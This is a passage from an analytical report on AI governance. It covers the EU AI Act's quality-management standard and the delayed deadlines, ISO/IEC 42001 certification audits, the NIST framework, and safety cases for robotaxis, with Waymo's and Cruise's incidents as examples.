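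A provider that uses EN 18286 has to set up, run and maintain a system for controlling how it develops AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists governance, documentation and control over the whole life of a system among its subjects, and the standard applies to every sector. It follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures for, among other things:

- choosing the conformity assessment procedure and managing changes to the system
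- checking the design, and testing before, during and after development
- collecting, labelling, storing and deleting data
- monitoring systems after sale and reporting incidents
- dealing with authorities and customers
- deciding which managers and staff answer for what

For the company in Lyon, this means that before an engineer can send a retrained ranking model to customers, someone has to decide whether the change is substantial, rerun the tests, update the file, approve the release and record each step.

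CEN-CENELEC overstated the standard's effect when it announced that the standard "changes everything". Good procedures make a company more likely to notice a biased model, but a company can follow them carefully and still set its limits too low. The presumption of conformity covers only the quality management system, not whether the ranking model is accurate enough or the training data are representative, which matter more to an applicant.

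The standards on those subjects are still missing. In July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, listed these drafts among others:

| Subject | Draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 |
| Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
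| Measuring and managing bias | prEN 18283 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

By late October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act and the rest were in development, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on a code of practice for them instead.

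The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard whenever the consultation on its draft went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The committee will deal with any comments from the consultation in the standard's next version. A standard could therefore be published with a flaw that experts had already found in the draft, and it would carry a presumption of conformity if the Commission's review missed the flaw.

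### Postponing the duties

The amending regulation postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

According to the regulation's preamble, lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because standards and other guidance were late and member states had not set up their authorities and assessment arrangements in time. Together, these delays made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. They thought keeping the original date could have raised costs considerably and jeopardized the start of the duties.

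Most providers will never need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, so delays in designating these bodies are easy to underestimate. The rules for designating them have applied since August 2025. But each designation must specify which kinds of AI the body may assess, and the official list of codes for this became law only in July 2026. The list has three codes for biometric systems and others for types of product and technology. A state could hardly have designated many bodies with a precise scope before the list existed.

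Notified bodies that already assess products such as lifts or medical devices can temporarily check the AI requirements too, if their existing designation covered certain points about independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Since that is six months before the product duties start, the arrangement mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. Only bodies designated under the Act itself can assess biometric systems.

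### For and against the delay

The best argument for waiting concerns biometrics. Without standards, every provider of a new biometric system would have needed a notified body in August 2026, and without enough notified bodies, some providers could not have lawfully sold even good products. Providers of other systems could have used internal control, but they would have had to guess what counts as adequate. They might then have had to redo much of the work once the standards came out, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

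The European Parliament and Council also cite consultations with stakeholders that revealed a need for more help and clarification. Such consultations are good evidence of what companies find confusing but weaker evidence of what compliance would cost, because no company had yet had to comply and companies that dislike a duty have a reason to give high estimates.

One argument against the delay is that standards are optional. A company can write down who its hiring tool could harm, keep logs and give recruiters a way to overrule a ranking without one. Lawmakers could have started these duties on time for hiring and credit, where no notified body is involved, and postponed only the requirements that are hard to interpret without a standard. Because they postponed all the requirements, applicants will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws for another 16 months. Those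 laws ban much of the harm, but they don't require a vendor to test its product and keep the results.

The delay also increases the number of systems that can avoid assessment, because the Act exempts those already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendments clarify that once a provider has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment. If the company in Lyon sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version for years, while a competitor that launches a day later needs the whole file, the declaration and the CE mark. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but the exemption has no end date for a hiring tool that private employers use.

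How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Most AI tools change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly if authorities treat retraining as a change of design. If they don't, it could last a long time. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a tool fairer.

The delay seems justified for biometrics and products, but harder to defend for everything else. It may not give providers what they were promised, because the new dates are fixed and the standards could be late again. The Commission approved EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If approval of the other standards takes as long, the committees would have had to finish them by about September 2026 to give providers a full year with approved standards before December 2027.

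## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It covers who is responsible for the AI, how staff assess its risks, and what they do when something goes wrong. An organisation can hire an outside certifier to confirm that it meets the standard, and several of the largest AI developers have done so. Certification is voluntary and covers the organisation, unlike the EU's conformity assessment, which will be compulsory and covers one AI system at a time.

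ISO/IEC (2023) define a management system as an organisation's policies and objectives and the processes for achieving them. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can set one up, so both the hypothetical bank and the company in Lyon that sells a hiring tool could apply for a certificate. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company certified to either standard already audits itself and keeps its documents in order, and can extend these routines to AI.

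### What the standard requires

The requirements are in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the bank would have to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the management system covers, and whose expectations it has to meet |
| 5. Leadership | Have top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set up methods for assessing risks and impacts, choose safeguards and set objectives |
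| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and training, and control its documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and put the safeguards into effect |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, and have top managers review what it finds |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

The bank needs an impact assessment as well as a risk assessment, so it has to consider applicants it wrongly refuses, even if the refusals cost it nothing.

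The standard sets no threshold for accuracy, bias or anything else, so a bank that tolerates a 5% error rate and one that tolerates 15% could both meet it by following their own rules. ISO/IEC define data quality as whether data meet the organisation's own requirements. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of three frameworks, notes that the definition of a high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, a contract or the law. *CORTEX* (2025) points out that the standard also doesn't list the technical ways AI can fail.

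### Annex A and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that limits a risk, such as a policy, a test or a second signature. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Most concern the seven subjects highlighted in *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making AI applications accountable. The rest cover the resources an AI system needs and how people use it.

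| Subject | What a control might mean for the bank |
|---|---|
| Policy | A written AI policy that somebody reviews |
| Roles | Named staff who answer for the loan model, and a way to report concerns about it |
| Resources | A record of the data, tools, computers and people the model depends on |
| Impact assessment | A process for working out whom the model could harm |
| Life cycle | Design records, tests before launch, monitoring and logs |
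| Data | Records of where the loan data came from and how staff cleaned them |
| Transparency | Information for users, and a plan for telling people about incidents |
| Use | Rules that keep the model to its intended purpose |
| Third parties | A clear split of duties between the bank, its suppliers and its customers |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists every control it needs and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. It can also add controls of its own. If the bank's only AI is a finished chatbot it bought, it might exclude the controls on collecting training data because the supplier does that work. That is a much better reason than a lack of staff, but an auditor would then want to know how the bank checks the supplier.

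Two organisations can therefore hold the same certificate but have adopted different controls. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a customer can ask to see that document. The certifier must confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, but treats almost everything else as confidential unless the client publishes it.

### From application to renewal

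*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reprints most of the rules that certifiers must follow.

1. **Application.** The bank states which activities and sites it wants covered, which processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped to build its management system. The certifier decides what expertise the audit needs and how long it should take. The calculation starts from the number of people involved in building and running AI, according to the contents of the final draft rules from ISO/IEC (2025).
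2. **Access.** The bank says in advance if confidentiality prevents it from showing the auditors anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit has to wait until the bank grants access.
3. **Stage 1.** The auditors read the documents: the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the rest. They write a report on whether the bank is ready and use it to plan the next stage.
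4. **Stage 2.** The auditors find out whether the bank does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch processes and take samples of records.
5. **Nonconformities.** A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditors have to record the exact requirement and the evidence, but may not suggest the cause or the solution. The bank works those out itself. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
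6. **Decision.** Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify the bank.
7. **Surveillance.** The auditors return at least once a year, the first time within 12 months of the decision. They look at complaints, changes, the bank's internal audits and its progress on earlier nonconformities, but don't have to repeat the full audit.
8. **Renewal.** The certificate lasts three years. Before it expires, the auditors examine the whole management system again.

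If the bank seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or blocks an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the bank hasn't solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

The bank proposes the scope of its certificate, which can be narrow. The standard allows an organisation to certify one part of itself, so the bank could put forward only its lending department and leave out the fraud department's AI altogether. But the certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the bank couldn't certify the team that writes the loan model's manual without the team that trains the model.

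### Testing one control: the impact assessment

Suppose the bank runs 20 AI systems and an auditor wants to know whether it assesses their effects on people.

The auditor first asks for the written procedure, which says who has to assess a system, when, and who approves the result. The auditor then asks for the register of AI systems, and might compare it with the bank's software purchases or with the tools that staff mention in interviews, because nobody can sample a system that isn't on the register.

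The auditor then picks, say, five of the 20 systems and asks for each one's assessment. The loan model's assessment should cover people the bank might wrongly refuse, including those with little credit history, and be dated before the launch. If the bank retrained the model in March, the auditor asks who decided whether the assessment needed an update and asks to see a record of that decision.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the bank does what it committed to in the assessment. If it promised that a loan officer would reread every refusal of someone with a short credit history, the auditor asks for a dozen of those files and talks to an officer. A missing signature on one form would probably be a minor nonconformity. If officers had never heard of the second reading, the auditor could treat it as major, because the bank would not be applying the safeguard it had documented.

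A sample can miss a lot. If the bank never assessed two of its 20 systems and the auditor picks five at random, the chance of missing both is

(15 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) ≈ 0.55

so the auditor would more likely than not find nothing wrong. In practice auditors choose the evidence according to risk, which helps if one of the two systems is an important one. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample.

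None of these steps involves running the loan model. The auditor can establish that the bank considered unfair refusals and acted on its own conclusions, but not how many unfair refusals there are. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives detailed guidance on assessing impacts, but no organisation can be certified as following it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

### Rules for the certifiers

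Certifiers of management systems have long worked under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for those who certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge matters such as data quality and ethics.

NABCB's checklist requires an auditor to have at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience with AI systems, 24 hours of training and some earlier audits. The team leader normally trains under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information security audits count instead, presumably because few people have done enough AI audits yet. One year with AI is little preparation for questioning the engineers at a company that trains frontier models. The rules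 partly make up for this by requiring the team as a whole to know the client's technology and business.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not do their internal audits, whatever the work is called. It cannot outsource the certification audit to another firm. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as in most of the earlier cases.

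Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules, and have only recently begun doing so for AI. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, observed certifiers' auditors working in the UK, the US, China and India. It gave its first accreditation to BSI, the British standards company. Of the seven certifiers that were close to accreditation in September 2025, at least two have since received it. LRQA announced its own, and Manufacturing Chemist reported ISOQAR's in *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS has ended its pilot and now handles applications routinely, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page.

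Other countries are at a similar point. By March 2026, the Dutch accreditation body and its US counterpart, ANAB, had also accredited BSI (BSI, 2026). ANAB requires certifiers to meet ISO/IEC 42006, and Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier using a draft of that standard. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers worldwide by September 2026.

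Some well-known certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, announced its certificate in November 2024 and that Anthropic got one in January 2025. Their auditors could not have worked to the final text of ISO/IEC 42006, which came out months later. Certifiers have had a chance to apply it at the yearly visits since then.

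### Who holds a certificate

There is no official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Such counts usually come from a yearly ISO survey of certificates issued by accredited certifiers. The 2024 survey counted 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for information security but did not include ISO/IEC 42001, according to totals published by GlobalSTD (2025). The training company NovelVista estimates that about 350 organisations were certified in mid-2026, based on unnamed industry compilations.

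That estimate is weak, and NovelVista has a commercial interest because it sells courses. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than 4% of the number for information security. A fifth of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS. Nearly all organisations that use AI therefore lack this certificate.

The holders do include many of the companies whose models everyone else uses. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and notes that the large technology companies have certified parts of their AI operations. The parts matter to a customer:

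- AWS announced certification for four services: Bedrock, on which customers build applications with large models; the workplace assistant Q Business; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.
- Microsoft's certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, according to AI Era.
- IBM's covers its Granite models, and Changi Airport in Singapore, which is not primarily an AI developer, has a certificate too, according to AI Governance Handbook.

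AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. It told customers that the result gave them further assurance about their own ability to build and operate AI applications responsibly on its services. This overstates the result, because the auditors examined only how AWS manages four services. A customer who builds a biased hiring tool on Bedrock is responsible for a system that the auditors did not examine.

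### What a certificate does not show

A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a documented, externally audited process for finding and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. CEPA notes that OpenAI's certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude.

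The rules for certifiers require every certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. They also forbid the holder to put the certifier's mark on a product. Auditors have to know the laws that apply to AI, but a management audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

As with the EU's quality management standard, good procedures help but do not guarantee good decisions. An organisation can accept a large risk, record its reasons and keep its certificate, as long as the decision followed its own procedure.

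One remedy is to add requirements that an auditor can test. The IAF (2025), then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, drew this lesson from Canada's pilot. ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, and in riskier fields it should be used alongside sector-specific schemes that set testable criteria and sampling rules, as certifiers already do for food safety and timber tracing. An AI product can also be certified separately. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 explains that the product's certifier can use the management certificate to avoid repeating checks.

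### Why the EU wanted its own standard

European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, according to EVS. But it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, unlike EN 18286, the separate standard for the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", while the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard, the organisation decides what its management system covers and which controls it needs, but a provider of a high-risk system can't exclude a legal duty under the Act by giving a reason in a statement of applicability. The Act also requires things that the standard does not address directly, such as a procedure for choosing the right conformity assessment.

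Much of the work overlaps, so a certified company will have a head start. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 to impress customers worldwide and the other to satisfy European authorities. It warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

### The NIST framework

The best-known American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary, and it groups the work into four functions:

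- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and build the habit of taking risks seriously. This supports the other three.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test and track those risks, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and prepare for incidents.

To map the risks of its loan model, the bank would identify people with short credit histories as a group at risk. To measure those risks, it would compare the group's refusal and error rates with everyone else's. To manage them, it might send the group's applications to a loan officer. The bank would do much the same under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard refers readers to the NIST framework for a description of the roles people play in an AI system's life.

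Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework has no comparable official certification, as CEPA notes. If the bank announces that it follows the framework, that is a first-party declaration. The bank can pay a consultant to confirm this, but no accreditation body has checked that the consultant is competent to do so, and nobody can withdraw the bank's status if it stops following the framework.

### Does certification change what organisations do?

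No study appears to measure whether an organisation's AI becomes safer, fairer or more reliable after certification. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification only began in 2024 and 2025. *CORTEX* cites some early research, including work by Biroğul on how adopting the standard can improve an organisation's AI ethics practices. That finding does not cover how AI systems affect people.

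Companies report benefits. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing risk, data security and privacy. This is plausible, but a company that has paid for a certificate has little reason to call it useless, and companies that volunteer for an audit may already have been well run. A fair test would compare the change in incidents or error rates after certification with the change over the same period at similar companies that never applied.

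ISO 14001, an environmental management standard in use for thirty years, gives an idea of how long such evidence can take. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary research from the Standards Council of Canada in which a 1% increase in certificates was associated with a 0.14% reduction in emissions per unit of GDP, and describes this as the first clear evidence on a national scale. The Council promotes standards, and its finding is a correlation. Countries that were cutting emissions anyway may also have had more companies that wanted the certificate. Similar research on AI would be harder because researchers don't yet have a measure of harm from AI that they can apply in the same way everywhere, as they can with emissions.

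## Self-driving cars: the safety case

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can certify a company without running its AI, but a company that wants to deploy driverless cars has to show that a particular car is safe enough on particular streets. It usually does so in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain how their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo, builds its safety case. Several older industries adopted safety cases after disasters, and some frontier AI companies now write similar arguments about their models.

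"Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, because no car is free of all risk. Someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and a safety case should show that decision.

### A small safety case for one city

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, day and night, on streets with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. Its top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk on those streets. Other claims support it:

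1. The taxis avoid crashes at least as well as a sober, attentive driver.
   - They detect pedestrians in time to stop, by day and at night.
   - They obey traffic lights, road signs and police officers.
2. If a sensor or computer fails, the taxi stops somewhere safe.
3. Remote staff, mechanics and hackers cannot easily make a taxi dangerous.
4. The company will notice problems after launch and can suspend the service.

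Each claim needs evidence. For example, the company may claim that its taxi detects pedestrians at night. At 40 mph, a taxi that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 32 metres to stop, so the company requires the detector to find every pedestrian within 50 metres. Engineers then record 3,000 encounters with pedestrians after dark, none of them used in training, and the detector finds the pedestrian every time. If it missed one pedestrian in 1,000, it would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only about 5% of the time. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000.

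The safety case should also state the doubts about its evidence. If only 40 of the 3,000 pedestrians used wheelchairs, the system could detect all 40 and still miss 7% of wheelchair users in general. The stopping distance is based on a dry road. If the engineers recorded mostly in the well-lit centre, the result may not hold in darker suburbs. The company could respond by collecting more data, or by keeping its taxis out of the suburbs at night until it has that data.

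According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo asks separately, for each branch of its safety case, whether the criterion is reasonable and whether credible evidence shows that the system meets it. The separation is useful because a perfect test result at 50 metres is weak evidence of safety if 50 metres was the wrong distance to test.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, applies to the vehicle as a whole. Its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), requires a safety case made up of claims and gives long lists of prompts, so that a company has to consider hazards it might otherwise forget. Its subjects include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the vehicle's whole life cycle, and how the vehicle interacts with people other than a driver. According to UL, the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

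A company conforms to UL 4600 by auditing itself and getting an independent assessment. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company. In ISO/IEC's terms, an employee's assessment is still a first-party check, even if the employee works separately from the engineers.

AMLAS is a more detailed method for building the safety case of just one machine-learned component, such as the pedestrian detector. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed it at the University of York and set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages, and the examples in the first two are theirs.

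1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers work out what the whole car needs from the component. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, for instance, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns this into something it can test on a model. A detector marks each pedestrian with a box, so one requirement might be that no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
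3. **Data.** The team specifies what data it needs, collects them and checks them. For the taxi, the specification should include dark streets and wheelchair users.
4. **Training.** Developers train the model and test it as they go.
5. **Verification.** The team checks the trained model against the safety requirements.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car and test the two together, since a detector that works on a desktop computer may run too slowly on the car's own.

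At the end of every stage, the team fills in a standard argument template. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the detector fails verification on wet roads, for example, the team may need new data or even a different requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, reports that the process produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

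AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given and assumes that the safety engineers have identified the right hazards for the whole car. If they never considered what the taxi should do after hitting somebody, even a flawless safety case for the detector won't address that hazard.

### Why test driving cannot settle it

A simpler way to assess the cars' safety would be to drive them and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for such a test in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND.

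In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was *F* = 0.0000000109. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than this, the company needs a run without deaths so long that a fleet with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

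(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety" calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The calculation is the same as for the 3,000 pedestrians, but fatal crashes are much rarer.

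Even this is optimistic, because a fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the test:

| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| A fifth | 55% |
| A tenth | 74% |

After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving the difference, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

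Injuries are more common than deaths, so a fleet could show that it causes no more of them than human drivers do after only 3.9 million miles without one. To drive enough miles to show the same for deaths, a company would have to put its cars on the road in large numbers, which is what the evidence was supposed to justify. It would also have changed the software many times along the way. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

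### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. At the 2013 human rate, about three people would have died over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant one. It compares less severe outcomes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The first two rows below are calculated from its published percentages.

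| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

This is strong evidence, even though the company produced it. Operators must report these crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. Peer-reviewed journals have also published its methods. Waymo cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes in which an airbag went off, which doesn't depend on having passengers, also fell by 82%.

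Waymo compares its robotaxis with average human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and only on surface streets. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles come from a system that no longer exists. Waymo pools data from different versions because there would be too little on each one alone.

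### How Waymo decides that a version is ready

Waymo cannot use crash records to approve a new version of its driving system, because those records accumulate only after the version is released. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure the company uses instead.

1. Before the evaluation starts, the experts responsible for each test method propose targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them.
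2. The teams assess the new version against twelve criteria. One compares its reactions in dangerous situations with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Another predicts its crash rate from real and simulated driving. Others cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.
3. The experts present their reports, and the committee recommends a decision.
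4. The board decides whether to release the version and how. It can cap the fleet's mileage, give some cities fewer miles than others, and release the version in stages.
5. Staff monitor the cars after release and can suspend all or part of the service.

The safety case is separate from this procedure. It sets out why the twelve criteria and the way Waymo applies them should lead to safe releases.

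The board judges all twelve criteria together and gives none priority, though a single event has blocked a release in the past. This seems sensible for a system with so many ways to fail, but it also lets a board that is keen to launch give little weight to a poor result on one criterion. For now, Waymo sets the targets, runs the tests and makes the decision. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. It says industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks.

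In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed employees to check that they follow these policies. According to Waymo, the programme met an international standard for safety cases and the guidance of an industry consortium. TÜV SÜD also spent several days on site examining how remote staff assist the cars. Waymo (2024) had announced an earlier TÜV SÜD review of its work with police, firefighters and other emergency services.

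These are third-party checks, but their scope is close to that of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo has a proper process for arguing that its cars are safe. Waymo's announcement does not mention the auditors testing a car or recalculating a predicted crash rate.

### Construction zones and school buses

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California the same month as that announcement. By May 2026 its cars had driven into freeway construction zones, and California restricted the service. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

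Sataua reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The ban will last until the company can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

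A similar problem arose with school buses. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this had worked, and found that most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo said the November freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its recall filing reported no collisions with the buses. Its crash statistics can therefore be correct and the regulators' concerns can also be justified. The statistics would not count a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone, and they exclude freeways from the human benchmark. A safety case for city streets would not carry over to freeways without new evidence, and regulators learned from the cars' behavior on freeways that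 the evidence for the first fix there was inadequate.

### What Cruise left out

That kind of check depends on companies reporting what happened. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the incident as an example of how quickly one accident can derail a robotaxi business.

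Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that they had not disclosed the dragging, and it suspended the company's driverless permits that month. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that staff had played the video or tried to, but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

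Cruise also hired the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic, a sensible response to most minor crashes. An outside reviewer of a claim such as "after a collision, the car moves to a safe place" might have asked how the car would detect a person underneath it.

Both outside reviews were thorough and critical, even though Cruise chose and paid the reviewers. But they came after the crash, when Cruise had already lost its permits and had strong reason to cooperate. The argument for giving regulators direct access to video and sensor data is much stronger after the Cruise incident, because a company that controls the record of a crash can also determine what its safety case has to explain.

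### Looking for support and missing the rest

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long objected that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and a neat tree of claims makes the result look more certain than it should. In the taxi example, an author who needs support for "detects pedestrians at night" may stop at the 3,000 successes, while someone trying to disprove the claim would look first at the wheelchair users.

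Favarò and colleagues at Waymo acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the objection may apply to their own structure, and describe two changes to counter it. First, alongside each argument and its evidence, the people who write the safety case must record the argument's limitations and the alternatives they rejected, with reasons. Second, different people run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

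Written counter-arguments help because a reviewer can see what the authors considered and challenge their reasons. But the authors choose which ones to write down, and may leave out the most awkward one or never think of it. Having different people write and review the argument reduces the temptation to defend one's own work, though they all work for a company that wants to launch. Outside reviewers would have less reason to be lenient, but they would need to be able to examine the evidence itself and add their own objections. Waymo describes TÜV SÜD's audit as covering the process for making the argument.

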